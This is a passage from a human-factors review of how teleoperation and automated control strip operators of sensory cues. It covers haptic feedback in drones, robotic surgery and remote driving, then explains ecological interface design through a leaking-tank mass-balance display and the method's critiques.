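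The link can help so much with a missing flare because the pilot can feel that the stick isn't moving back before the mistake is visible in the aircraft's path. With independent sticks, the pilot has to wait until the aircraft is coming down too fast, which leaves little time to correct it. Pilots also spent more time looking out of the window during approaches with linked sticks, so the cue did not compete with the view as another display might have.

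The effect is much larger than any in the party-line experiments, but the tasks were different. Wolfert's pilots had the authority to take over and only one colleague to watch, while the crews in the MIT study had to pick a sentence out of continual radio talk and then perhaps question a controller. Wolfert's experiment also tested errors where a few seconds decided the outcome, so linked sticks might help less when a problem develops over several minutes and the crew has other evidence of it.

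Accident records are consistent with a benefit from linked controls. Wolfert collected reports of 40 hard landings and 129 tailstrikes on jets over ten years. Aircraft with independent sidesticks made 31% of the flights but had 47.5% of the hard landings and 41.8% of the tailstrikes. Per flight, they had about twice as many hard landings as other jets and 1.6 times as many tailstrikes. Wolfert draws no conclusion about the cause, and these aircraft differ from other jets in ways besides their sticks.

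## Teleoperation: what is lost at a distance and what happens when it is put back

A pilot whose sidestick stays still while a colleague moves the other one can at least hear the engines and feel the aircraft sink. In *teleoperation*, a person controls a machine from a distance through sensors and a communication link, and usually knows only what the link carries. Draper and Ruff, in *Multi-Sensory Displays and Visualization Techniques Supporting the Control of Unmanned Air Vehicles*, describe the ground station of the Predator, a US Air Force surveillance drone developed in the 1990s. Its pilot and camera operator watch screens showing camera views, a map and flight data. When the drone hits sudden turbulence, the only sign is a jerk in the picture, which operators may miss or fail to recognise as turbulence.

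A satellite link can also delay a drone's response to its pilot's command by several seconds. At 70 knots, the slow end of its cruising speed, a Predator covers more than 100 metres in three seconds.

Delay makes touch especially hard to send, and a force can be lost to the operator even when a sensor at the far end measures it perfectly. Suppose a surgeon works through a link with a half-second delay, and the instrument meets bone. The surgeon feels nothing at first and keeps pushing. Then the resistance arrives all at once and throws the hand back, lifting the instrument off the bone. Half a second later the resistance vanishes, and the hand plunges in again. *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* (Abayazid, 2026) notes that devices for reproducing forces typically update them 500 to 1,000 times a second, and that delay can limit how strong haptic (touch) feedback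 may be before it becomes unstable.

### Seeing through a keyhole

Vision suffers too, although most remote stations serve it better than the other senses. Someone standing in a room can glance sideways and notice things at the edge of their view without trying. An operator with one forward-facing camera sees a narrow cone and has to turn the camera or the whole robot to see anything else. *Overcoming the Keyhole in Human-Robot Coordination*, by Voshell, Woods and Phillips, reports that people who handle robots in the field call this looking through a soda straw. Researchers call it the keyhole effect, a term they first used for people searching large bodies of data on a screen. The Finnish control room operators had a similar view of their plant, but they could call up another page, whereas a robot's operator may have to drive the robot somewhere else.

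Voshell and his colleagues built a simulated search-and-rescue task based on experience with robots at the World Trade Center. Pilot studies showed that the usual performance measures were inadequate for tasks that combined control with exploration, so the researchers analysed the shape of the robot's path instead. If a robot wanders back and forth, its operator may be lost, which the researchers couldn't tell from the finishing time alone.

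A single camera also makes size and distance hard to tell apart. A gap 60 cm wide at 2 metres fills as much of the picture as a gap 90 cm wide at 3 metres, but a robot 70 cm wide fits through only the second. In *Perceiving Aperture Widths During Teleoperation*, Butler (2008) drew on earlier work on remote perception by Tittle, Roesler and Woods, and on reports that search-and-rescue operators had trouble judging whether a robot would fit through an opening. Her experiment tested two possible remedies.

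One remedy is to use how the image changes as the robot moves. If the robot drives forward 1 metre, the near gap appears twice as wide as before, but the far one only one and a half times as wide. An operator who knows how far the robot has moved could in principle work out which gap it is facing. The other remedy is to place the camera so that the front of the robot is in the picture and the operator can judge the gap's size against it. Neither remedy needs a new kind of sensor. A later section covers displays that draw the video, a map and the robot itself in one scene.

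### A stick that jolts

Draper and Ruff tried to give drone pilots back the feel of turbulence, using a simulator modelled on the Predator's station. Each participant made 16 landings, each with a gust that was mild or severe, sideways or vertical, and near the runway or far from it. In half of the landings, the control stick jolted along with the picture, in the direction of the gust and in proportion to its strength.

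The jolts made participants more aware of the turbulence. The effect was smaller for mild gusts near the runway, perhaps because people about to land were already alert. But participants rated the landings as harder with the jolts, since they had to work against a stick that moved on its own. They called the cue useful but far too strong for actual flying.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from touch. The stick gave a second warning of something the picture already showed, and a beep might have worked as well. Draper and Ruff recognised this and began a follow-up with a second cue that did not involve touch.

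Some drone control sticks push back when the drone gets close to an obstacle. Unlike a beep, this warning can steer the drone, because the pilot's hand gives way a little and the drone may respond as if the pilot had intended the movement. *AeroHaptix* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the pilot loses some control and the drone tends to oscillate. It therefore proposes moving the warning to a wearable device that vibrates on the side where the obstacle is, so that nothing pushes the steering hand.

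Pilots may also resist a force they don't understand. *Increasing Acceptance of Tactile Feedback in UAV Teleoperations by Visualizing Force Fields* reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology in which the screen showed pilots the force fields that the stick was responding to. As with the party line, pilots' preferences were a poor guide to a cue's usefulness. They preferred flying with this display, but it made no significant difference to their safety, performance or workload.

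### Touch in robotic surgery

Researchers have run far more experiments on robot-assisted surgery. The surgeon sits at a console, usually only a few metres from the patient, and moves hand controllers while the robot repeats the movements with instruments inside the body. Most commercial systems send no force back, so surgeons learn to judge force by watching the tissue stretch, a skill known as visual haptics. It works less well for a steady pull, because tissue under constant tension hardly moves.

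*The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) combined 56 studies, with 768 participants in total, that compared people's performance on a surgical robot with and without touch feedback. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a value above 0.8 is large.

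With touch feedback, participants applied less force on average (*g* = 0.83), finished sooner (0.83) and were more accurate (1.50). If individual results follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.83 means the average participant with feedback did better than about 80% of those without it. But the benefit depended heavily on who the participants were.

| Participants | Less force (*g*) | Less time (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
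| No surgical training | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Medical training, at most a year of practice in the procedure | 0.68 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Years of experience in the procedure | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.38 (not significant) |

Experts have probably learned to see most of what the feedback would let them feel. The effect also depended on the task, and feedback appears to help most where the surgeon's view is worst. The largest effects were in catheterisation, where feedback reduced both force (1.72) and time (2.07). In this procedure, the surgeon guides a thin tube through a blood vessel using only a coarse X-ray or similar image, and a slight push can puncture the vessel. Feedback made no significant difference to force or time in cutting tasks, where the robot's camera gives a sharp three-dimensional picture.

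These averages come from many very small experiments. The figure for average force is based on 249 people in 52 groups, about five per group, and only two groups of experts had their accuracy measured. Results also varied widely. For success rates, which mostly meant identifying tissue by pressing on it, the average benefit was 0.80, but Bergholz and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a comparable new setting could lie anywhere between −1.36 and 2.96. So feedback might do substantial harm in some settings.

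Surgeons have since begun to use touch feedback on patients. Intuitive Surgical launched the da Vinci 5 in the United States in 2024, with optional instruments that measure pushes and pulls at their tips and relay them to the surgeon's hands. The surgeon can set the feedback to off, low, medium or high. In *Force in robotic thoracic surgery*, Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025) analysed the system's records of 444 chest operations by 73 surgeons. The median force was 1.79 newtons with the feedback off, about the weight of a 180-gram object. It fell with each higher setting, to 1.32 newtons on high.

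The surgeons had done a median of 592 earlier operations with da Vinci robots, so this seems to contradict the small effect for experts. However, they chose the settings themselves, and may have turned the feedback up for delicate work and left it off when they expected to pull hard. Kneuertz and colleagues, some of whom work for Intuitive, acknowledge this. They also cite a bench test in which 28 surgeons of varying experience operated on a plant-based model organ. Depending on the task, the maximum force was 36% to 55% lower on the high setting than with the feedback off.

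The records didn't include how patients recovered, so they can't show whether gentler pulling helps patients. Kneuertz and colleagues cite an experiment on dogs in which forces above 2 newtons damaged the lung and liver, and they note that surgeons using medium or high feedback mostly stayed below that level. But the forces in the dog experiment came from an instrument squeezing the tissue, and the da Vinci 5 figures leave out squeezing.

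A smaller study suggests that force feedback may do more to prevent sudden jerks than to reduce ordinary pulling force. Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama (2026), in *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology*, examined 13 operations for rectal cancer by one expert surgeon. The instrument that pulls tissue taut so that another can cut it had a median peak force of 36 newtons with the feedback off, 19 on low and 10 on medium, while its average force hardly changed.

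The three operations without feedback were the surgeon's first on the new machine, so some of the drop may reflect practice. The surgeon also used this instrument for about 82 minutes per operation with feedback off but only 25 on medium, which left less time for an extreme peak to occur. Shorter use can't explain much of the drop between off and low, because the surgeon used the instrument for about 71 minutes per operation on low.

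The surgeon never chose the high setting, because the resistance felt strong enough to interfere with a smooth pull. The same trade-off appears with a Japanese robot that creates resistance with compressed air. In *Initial Experience with the Saroa Surgical System in Robot-Assisted Hysterectomy*, surgeons reported handling tissue more precisely, but long operations with strong feedback tired their fingers and forearms. Like the Predator stick, these systems make the operator do physical work to receive the information.

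Erstad, Fazal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 surgeons who had used the da Vinci 5 for *Qualitative perspectives of early surgeon users*. Surgeons with higher caseloads tended to find the force feedback useful for teaching but not for their own practice, which agrees with the pattern in the experiments. One surgeon, however, had started using the robot for large hernias he used to avoid doing with it, because he was less worried about tearing tissue. If others do the same, the average patient may become harder to treat, and a comparison of injury rates before and after the new instruments could miss a real benefit. Another surgeon said that nobody yet knew how much force was safe. Some of the researchers work for Intuitive, which also supplied the list of surgeons.

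### Driving a car from a desk

Remote driving is one possible backup for driverless cars that cannot continue by themselves. Engineers must decide how much of a car to recreate around the remote driver's seat. The most expensive part is probably the equipment that tilts and shakes the seat to imitate the car's movements.

Simulating motion for remote drivers may not be worthwhile at low speeds. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology compared people driving a real car from inside with people driving it remotely, with and without simulated motion. DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) reports that the simulated motion brought no measurable advantage in performance or driving experience. Remote drivers still did worse than drivers in the car. Either the lack of motion was not the reason, or the simulation was too poor to replace the real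 thing.

Sound and vibration seem to matter more for judging speed. In an experiment by Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues, these cues gave remote drivers a better sense of how fast they were going. Simulated motion helped drivers sense the road surface, and they moved the throttle back and forth more often when driving slowly over disturbances, but it did not significantly improve their performance in a more dynamic driving test. Participants liked all three cues together best.

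In *Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving*, the same group (Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues, 2024) also studied steering feel by having people drive a car both from inside and remotely. Remote drivers kept less accurately to their lane, drove more slowly and corrected the steering more often. When weaving between cones, they turned the wheel further and produced larger sideways acceleration. A driver in the car would have felt that acceleration, which may be what normally restrains people. Yet remote drivers needed less steering force than they would in a car, and less of the wheel's tendency to return to the centre, so copying the real wheel exactly would have given them more of both than they needed.

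A remote station doesn't have to imitate a car. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?*, Wolf, Taupitz and Diermeyer (2024) tested three ways of controlling a miniature vehicle. With a steering wheel, participants chose path and speed at the same time. With a mouse and keyboard or a touchscreen, they entered the two separately. They preferred separate entry, but it took longer. The extra time would matter a great deal in moving traffic, but little when a car has to creep around a parked van.

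### Steering all the time or stepping in

The remote drivers discussed so far steered continuously. A remote operator may instead watch one or more vehicles that drive themselves, or attend to a vehicle only when it requests help. These jobs require different information. Someone who is steering needs to know at every moment how the vehicle is responding, so delay and missing vibration affect them directly. Someone who connects to a car that has stopped in front of road works doesn't need vibration, because the car is stationary, but has to find out quickly why it stopped, what it has tried and what is behind it. Bainbridge described the same difficulty for operators who suddenly take over an industrial plant without having followed what it was doing.

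*Remote Monitoring and Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) covers both watching and steering vehicles remotely, and whether a virtual reality headset would suit these jobs. Participants remarked that the headset's picture was not as sharp as a monitor's, though a headset might be expected to widen the operator's restricted view. The participants had driving licences but no training as remote operators, and there were too few of them to reveal subtle differences between the conditions. The simulated link had almost no delay, so the experiments probably understate how hard steering over a real network would be.

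*Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested several ways for a remote operator to guide an automated vehicle past road works, with 23 fairly young participants. The street was nearly straight, road conditions were ideal, and each participant had a single monitor, with no delay and no feedback beyond the basic display. These deliberately simple conditions make the control methods easier to compare, and the researchers suggest that the results can serve as a best case. But the experiment cannot show whether operators on call would benefit from additional cues, because it left them out. The researchers also mention an earlier study by Kettwich and colleagues, in which participants who had seven monitors said that one would suffice. This shows what the participants felt they needed, but they may not have noticed what information they got from the other six.

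### Loaders without engine noise

Underground mining offers evidence from people who do this work every day. *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, a paper by Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas for the 2026 World Mining Congress, describes a mine that in 2022 began to automate its loaders, the machines that scoop up broken rock and carry it through the tunnels. The researchers observed the work for three days and interviewed ten people, including five control room operators. Some operators ran one loader and others ran up to three.

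The operators had camera views, readings from the loaders and visual alerts such as traffic-light symbols. They had no audible alarms and could not hear the loader or feel it vibrate. One operator said he had more control when driving manually. From the control room, operators found it hard to stop the tyres from slipping, which damages them, because they could not see the road clearly. Someone in the cab would probably also feel or hear a wheel start to spin. The mine made up for part of what was missing by adding another view, from a camera at the back of the loader.

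The control room also separated operators from the crew. The people underground worked a different shift, and operators generally talked to them only when a task required it. Mistakes in these tasks could be dangerous. For example, someone collecting a loader underground had to install barriers, secure openings and reattach chains, so they needed to know what the control room operator had been doing in the area. Operators said that manual work had involved more talk, partly because crew members could swap tasks. The mine held a weekly pre-start meeting, but some operators had lost interest in it. Shift handovers were short, and operators did not all pass on the same information.

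Operators disagreed about workload. One found it similar to that of manual driving, while another found the control room more demanding because it was hard to concentrate after watching for a long time. A third said that conditions underground had added their own pressure. Wi-Fi dropouts also sometimes interrupted the work, cutting operators off from every cue.

Codoceo-Contreras and colleagues consider the missing sound and vibration a weakness of the system. Their judgement is reasonable, but they did not count missed faults or compare accidents before and after automation, and the views of five operators at one mine are not enough to confirm it. Automation also took people away from moving machinery and unstable ground, which the researchers call an undeniable benefit. Adding a microphone to each loader would not reduce that benefit, but with three loaders per operator, it might cause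 the same confusion as piping the sound of every pump into a control room.

### One cue or several

Most of these experiments add or remove a single cue, which is the clearest way to find out what it does, but cues may depend on each other. *TriPilot-FF* (2026) describes a system for controlling a robot remotely with the hands and feet. The pedals give feedback about obstacles, and the hand controls give feedback about force. Fourteen people, 11 of them novices, tried it in three tasks and rated their workload, with higher numbers meaning more effort. In one task the robot carried something that blocked its camera, and in another it moved through a narrow space.

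| Feedback available | Carrying with a blocked view | Moving through a narrow space |
|---|---|---|
| Pedals and force | 30.7 | 36.4 |
| Force only | 58.7 | 54.9 |
| Pedals only | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Neither | 59.6 | 60.5 |

In the carrying task, losing either kind of feedback was nearly as bad as losing both. Adding both kinds to a system with no feedback reduced workload by 29 points, while adding force feedback alone would have reduced it by less than one point. An engineer who tried only force feedback might have concluded that it was useless.

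Most of the raters had little experience with robots, and they may have judged any incomplete version harshly once they had tried the full one. Their ratings are still a reason to be careful with experiments that find no benefit from restoring a single cue. Simulated motion, for example, might help a remote driver only when combined with something else the station lacks.

### Whether the cue has to resemble the original

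Some of the most useful artificial cues do not imitate anything a person on the spot would feel. Many of the surgical experiments used *virtual fixtures*, in which the hand controller gives feedback at points marked in advance, such as near delicate tissue. A surgeon operating directly by hand would feel nothing at those points. Bergholz and colleagues found no significant difference between virtual fixtures and real contact forces in how much they improved accuracy or saved time.

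*Full-Body Haptic Cueing for Augmented Operator Perception* extends this to something people have no natural sense of, the shape of a swarm. Participants in virtual reality steered a swarm of drones through a slalom while wearing vests and sleeves that vibrated when the formation was losing its shape or a gate was near. With the vibration, they kept the formation together better and knew more about where the following drones were, without reporting a higher workload. The vibration helped them only modestly in finding the gates.

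A cue can also replace talk between crew members. The Predator's pilot sees a wide picture and often spots a target outside the camera operator's narrow view, so the operator needs directions to find it. Draper and Ruff let the pilot mark the spot with a cursor, which drew a line on the operator's screen showing which way to turn the camera and how far. This cut the time to find a target by almost half compared with talking, reduced the workload and seems to have made the crew talk less. Draper and Ruff regarded the reduced talk as an advantage because it left the audio channel free for other information. Norman's example of the captain and first officer suggests that it may also have a drawback, because a crew that talks less has fewer occasions to mention that something seems odd.

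Abayazid's review of 77 studies supports putting useful information ahead of physical realism. On this view, feedback is redundant if it does not measurably improve performance, is too weak to notice, duplicates what another sense provides, or adds to the workload without improving the result. The results above mostly fit these criteria. Touch feedback helped when an X-ray gave a poor view and made little difference when an expert could see the tissue clearly. The jolting stick was easy to notice but made the pilots work harder.

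Familiar forces may still be worth reproducing when a person already knows how to interpret them. A surgeon who learned to operate by hand knows how tissue should resist, and Kneuertz and colleagues suggest that force feedback could ease the change to a robot. The surgeon would have to learn an arbitrary pattern of buzzes from the beginning.

The more important difference is that a raw signal can reveal faults nobody expected. The swarm vest conveys only formation and distance to the gate, the two quantities its designers chose, so it would not respond to a rattling motor until the formation changed. A microphone next to the motor would pick up the rattle, along with a great deal of useless noise. The experiments above tested cues for problems the researchers had already chosen, such as gusts, obstacles and excessive force, which favors artificial cues designed for exactly those problems.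 Raw sound or vibration would be most likely to prove useful in a trial with a fault that the designers of the artificial cue had not known about.

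## How ecological interface design works

A designed cue responds only to the quantities its designer chose. Ecological interface design (EID) is a method for choosing them. Designers who follow it work out which relations govern a system, including physical laws such as the conservation of mass, and draw them on the display. These laws still hold during a fault that nobody foresaw, so the display should still be useful then.

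The word "ecological" refers to the psychologist James J. Gibson's work on how people and animals perceive their surroundings. Gibson argued that we directly perceive what our surroundings allow us to do. A tired walker sees that a rock is good for sitting on, without measuring it or reasoning it out. Gibson called such possibilities *affordances*. A driver also sees a "field of safe travel", the space ahead that the car can enter without hitting anything.

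Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, pointed out that plant operators can't directly see some of what matters to them. For example, they need to know whether as much energy is leaving a reactor as entering it, but they can't tell by looking at the pipes. A conventional control room has one indicator for each sensor, and operators have to work out the rest. Vicente and Rasmussen compared this to tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms, with 15 dials showing the coordinates of the shoe, the arms and the two laces. Someone relying on those dials would find it hard even to notice that a lace had snapped.

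Vicente and Rasmussen took their remedy from the psychologist Sverker Runeson, who distinguished *rote* from *smart* instruments. A ruler is a rote instrument. It measures length, so anyone who wants the area of a triangle must know the formula and do the calculation. A planimeter is a smart instrument because it measures the area of a flat figure directly. EID similarly aims to let operators see properties such as a mass balance without calculating them. Vicente and Rasmussen accepted that a computer can never be as transparent a medium as daylight, so the directness of an operator's perception through it is a matter of degree.

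### Five levels of description

Before drawing anything, the designer describes the work domain, which is the system being controlled, using Jens Rasmussen's *abstraction hierarchy*. The hierarchy describes the system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. The table applies it to the leaking tank discussed earlier, ten minutes after the leak opens.

| Level | What it contains for the tank | State at minute 10 |
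|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supplying customers and keeping the level at its setpoint | The tank still meets both goals |
| Abstract function | Conservation of mass: inflow = outflow + water going into storage | 1 litre per second is unaccounted for |
| Generalised function | Supplying, storing and removing water | The store is losing water and the supply is making up the loss |
| Physical function | The valve, tank and pump, with their settings and limits | The tank leaks and the valve is further open than demand requires |
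| Physical form | The size, position and appearance of each part | There is a hole in the tank and water on the floor |

For anything at a given level, the level above explains why it is there and the level below explains how it works. The valve is there to supply water, which maintains the mass balance and so keeps customers supplied. Reading down the same chain shows the means available for each goal. A part can serve several functions, some of them shared with other parts.

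Vicente and Rasmussen noted that faults spread upwards through these levels. A leak first disturbs the storage of water, then the mass balance, and finally the goals. In this tank, the controller keeps the disturbance from reaching the top level for 50 minutes, so the tank still meets its goals although every other level has changed.

The hierarchy contains no procedures. A display based on an analysis of tasks suits the steps operators normally take, but it may hinder anyone who needs to do something else. Designers who start from the work domain instead try to show everything the system can do, so that operators can find their own way to the goal. For example, if a plant has two pipes that can each feed both of its reservoirs, an operator who loses one pipe can see that the other could supply both reservoirs.

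### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen also distinguished three ways people control a system. *Skill-based behaviour* is practised movement that needs little conscious attention, as when the papermaker corrected a thin spot without looking up from his book. In *rule-based behaviour*, a familiar cue leads to a stored response, such as opening a valve when the level is low. *Knowledge-based behaviour* is reasoning from an understanding of how the system works. It is slow and prone to error, but people need it in unanticipated events, when no stored response fits.

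EID has a design principle for each of the three. To support skills, operators should be able to act directly on the display, for instance by dragging a pointer to open a valve, and the parts of the display should correspond to the parts of the movement. To support rules, the designer should give the system's constraints a consistent visible form, so that the cues operators respond to reflect the real state of the process. To support knowledge-based reasoning, the display should show the whole abstraction hierarchy, so that operators don't have to remember how everything is connected.

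The second principle matters most for silent compensation. An operator may have learned the rule "if the level is normal, leave the tank alone". This works when the mass balance is also normal, which it nearly always is. During the leak, the level stays normal but the mass balance does not, so the rule leads to the wrong response. A cue based on the mass balance would not mislead the operator in this way.

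In *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, an early statement of the method, Rasmussen and Vicente (1988) wrote that an interface should support all three kinds of behaviour without forcing people to a higher level than the task demands. The same display therefore has to be easy to use in routine work and detailed enough for reasoning about a strange fault. Rasmussen and Vicente suspected that these aims might conflict, in which case they preferred to give up some ease of perception, because the risk of disaster is greatest when operators have to reason.

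### Drawing the mass balance

Vicente and Rasmussen's example is DURESS, a simulated plant in which an operator supplies two heated reservoirs with water at 40 °C and 20 °C. For each reservoir, the display has a bar for the inflow at the top, a bar for the outflow at the bottom, and a scale for the volume at the side. A line joins the ends of the two bars, and its slope shows how fast the volume should be changing. When the bottom bar is longer than the top one, the reservoir is draining faster than it is filling.

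On such a display, the leaking tank at minute 10 would have a top bar of 11 and a bottom bar of 10. The sloping line means the level should be rising, and in this tank an extra litre per second would raise it by 3 cm a minute. But the level is steady, so the water must be going somewhere else.

To see this, the operator has to compare the slope with the movement of the level. For the tank, a designer could save them the comparison by building the change in level into the shape:

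1. Draw the inflow as a horizontal bar, with 1 cm for each litre per second.
2. Draw the outflow as a second bar below it, starting from the same left edge.
3. Lengthen the lower bar by the amount of water going into storage, which is the floor area multiplied by the rate at which the level is rising. If the level is falling, shorten the bar instead.
4. Join the two bars at both ends.

If all the water is accounted for, the shape is a rectangle. If some is missing, the lower right corner moves inwards and the right-hand side slopes. This is a *configural display*, in which several variables form one shape that changes when the relation between them breaks. The table shows how the shape would look in five situations, with all flows in litres per second.

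| Situation | Inflow (top edge) | Outflow | Going into storage | Bottom edge | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal running | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Busy morning | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Refilling the tank | 15 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Leak, minute 10 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Leak, minute 56 | 15 | 10 | −0.6 | 9.4 | 5.6 |

A busy morning widens the rectangle but leaves its sides straight, while the leak makes one side slope. By minute 10 the gap is a centimetre wide, 40 minutes before the controller runs out of range and 46 minutes before the level alarm. If the designer marks the valve's limit of 15 on the top bar, the operator can see that 4 litres per second are left. The gap has grown by 1 litre per second in ten minutes, so at that rate the leak will use up the rest in about another 40 minutes.

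DURESS has no automatic level controller, so its operator sets the valves by hand. The shape also works for an automated tank because the balance is the same whether a person or a controller opens the valve.

The display needs these measurements:

- the inflow, from a flow meter
- the outflow, from a second flow meter
- the level, recorded often enough to calculate how fast it is changing
- the position of the valve and whether the pump is running, to show what the parts are doing

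Only the first three go into the balance. The valve position helps the operator detect other faults. In one of Vicente and Rasmussen's examples, the operator can tell that a valve is blocked because it is set open but nothing flows through it.

The shape can be no more accurate than the measurements behind it. If each flow meter may be off by 2%, together they could show a false gap of about 0.4 litres per second, and the operator could not be sure of the leak until about minute 4. The level reading also needs smoothing, because a ripple that raises it by 1 mm from one second to the next looks like 2 litres per second going into storage. Measuring the change over a whole minute reduces this error to about 0.03 litres per second but adds a short delay.

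A gap also doesn't show its cause, which could be a leak or a faulty meter. At the Texas City refinery, the falling level reading would have made the gap larger than the whole inflow. That would have been a strong hint that the gauge was wrong, but someone would still have had to draw that conclusion.

### The same moment on a mimic display and an alarm list

A mimic display shows the tank as a diagram of pipes, valve and pump, with readings beside them. At minute 10, with the same sensors, it would show an inflow of 11, an outflow of 10 and a normal level. These readings contain all the information about the leak, but the two flows may be at opposite ends of the diagram among dozens of other numbers. The operator has to notice that they differ, subtract one from the other, and check that the level isn't rising.

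Vicente and Rasmussen compared their display with a conventional diagram of DURESS that showed the goals, settings and layout, but not the balances or the flows through the pipes. Some of the advantage they describe would therefore come from the additional data in their display. A mimic display is also good at showing where things are, which an operator needs to know to isolate a leak. For this reason, the ecological version of DURESS keeps the pipework as the lowest level of the hierarchy and places the balances beside it.

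The alarm list is empty at minute 10, and its first entry, for a low level, appears at minute 56. But an engineer who knows the balance formula could attach an alarm to the gap. If it were set at half a litre per second, it would sound at minute 5, even if the operator was looking at something else. For this leak, that might well be better than a shape on a screen.

The display is more useful after the alarm, because the operator can see whether the gap is growing, how much reserve is left, and whether closing a valve makes any difference. It also helps with faults for which nobody set an alarm limit. In DURESS, a reservoir's temperature depends on the volume of water and the energy it contains. The display connects the three with a diagonal line whose slope changes with the volume. If the temperature drifts and the diagonal has moved, the operator should look for the cause in the water balance.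 If the diagonal hasn't moved, the cause is in the energy balance, and the operator should check whether the energy coming in or going out has changed. A low-temperature alarm wouldn't show which balance to check.

Beginners could learn from the diagonal too. Changing the volume in DURESS also changes the temperature, so it is best to settle the volume first. In an experiment by Moray, Lootsteen and Pajak on a similar system, most people needed 12 trials to discover this. Vicente and Rasmussen expected operators to learn it sooner if they could watch the diagonal tilt, though they had not yet tested this.

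### What the method claims to restore

EID makes relations visible, but it doesn't reproduce the noise of a pump, the smell of a chemical or a colleague's hesitation. Vicente and Rasmussen limited their paper to visual displays and left the other senses to future research.

The balance can be a better cue to a leak than the sound of running water, because it shows how much water is escaping and an operator can read it from another building. But someone who hears the water can follow the sound to the hole, without needing flow meters.

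Other faults don't affect the mass balance. The corroded tank whose wall an operator saw moving had lost no water, so its mass balance would still have appeared as a perfect rectangle. A designer could add a sensor for the wall's thickness or movement, but only after thinking of that kind of failure. Vicente and Rasmussen recognised this problem in their shoe-tying example, where the tension in the lace would help reveal a break, but the imagined designer had not thought it relevant and provided no dial for it. Gibson had warned that people who see through an instrument can't test what they see in the usual way. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that users of an ecological display have to trust its designer.

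They replied that the hierarchy should still allow operators to control the system in abnormal conditions, because physical laws don't change and the designers know what equipment they installed. This argument is persuasive once a fault has disturbed a flow of mass or energy, but less so for early warnings, since a tacit signal may come from a process that has not yet disturbed either flow.

Vicente and Rasmussen also held that experiments should test only the form of a display, because analysis can determine what it should contain. That seems too confident, because an analyst can check that a display shows conservation of mass but has no similar way to check for cues that nobody thought of. Watching experienced people at work is one way to find some of these cues.

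### Concerns and misconceptions

After EID had been used in many fields for 25 years, Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) wrote in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* that projects including their own had led to usability concerns and misconceptions about it. They expected the label "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrated on supporting "productive thinking". They have also replied to several of the concerns in other publications.

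In *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?*, Flach describes EID as a process for exploring a work domain, though it is sometimes mistaken for a particular style of graphics. The interfaces it produces may look nothing alike. His examples include a display of a landing aircraft's energy and another of the factors in a patient's risk of heart disease. He argues that designers should aim to shape users' mental models, and that interviews rarely give them enough to build on. The landing display came from engineers who had found that automatic control was more stable when it was based on the aircraft's energy, and most pilots doubted that it would help.

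Ecological interface design starts from the physics of the system, so it doesn't depend on operators describing the cues they use, which they can't fully do. But people also rely on cues that have nothing to do with the physics. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) mentions that early electronic replacements for pilots' paper documents left no room for the yellow tags and folded corners that pilots used to organise them. The paper recommends studying such habits before replacing anything. For aircraft, where instruments need certification and crews already know them, it advises adding ecological graphics to the existing displays.

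An ecological display should help operators understand a situation, though the principle of not forcing people to a higher level of cognitive control than necessary can sound like a call to minimize thought. Van Paassen and colleagues discuss a cockpit display that draws wedge-shaped zones around combinations of speed and heading that would bring two aircraft too close together. A pilot could treat it as a game of moving an arrow out of the wedges, but if that were its only use, a computer might as well give the order to turn left. In van Paassen and colleagues' experiments, pilots seldom reacted at once and mostly used the picture to understand how the conflict would develop. They also said they preferred this additional insight to displays that only gave commands.

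#### Visual complexity

A tank with one balance is easy to display, but a plant may have hundreds of balances. Vicente and Rasmussen answer that operators can start with the goals and follow only the branch where something is wrong. They also argue that a power plant is difficult to control in any case, and that the display should not make it harder. Flach replies that a configural display doesn't force operators to choose between detail and overview, because each value stays readable within the larger shape.

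These replies explain how a good display can cope with complexity, but a designer may not find one. Van Paassen and colleagues report that one of their displays for keeping aircraft apart used shapes that seemed too complex to be usable. They simplified others by leaving things out. Showing the effect of every possible turn would take far too many dimensions, so they assumed that pilots turn at the usual bank angle of about 25 to 30 degrees. This makes the zones simple to draw, but they are accurate only for pilots who turn that way.

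The method also gives designers little help with drawing the display. Upton, Doherty and O'Regan (2007), in *Usability Evaluation of an Ecological Interface for Process Control Health Monitoring*, complained that the visual principles are quite abstract and sometimes difficult to apply. Vicente and Rasmussen kept them abstract on purpose because they thought every domain needed its own solution. Van Paassen and colleagues say that their displays took trial and error. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed applications of the method and found that designers use it in different ways. A good or bad result with one ecological display may therefore reflect the designer's ingenuity as much as the method.

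#### Training

Ecological interface design borrows from a theory of direct perception, but its displays still take training to understand. Its developers, Vicente and Rasmussen, designed for experienced operators who had been through rigorous training, and wrote that a display alone would not prepare people for faults they had never met. The sloping side of the tank's rectangle, for example, is meaningful only to someone who knows that it stands for missing water.

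The opposite worry is that people will learn to use the display without learning how the system works. Bainbridge speculated about this, and there is some evidence for it. In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019) cite an earlier process-control study in which some students who learned by discovery over six months gained only shallow knowledge and came to depend on the display. Borst's team therefore tried combining the display with instruction.

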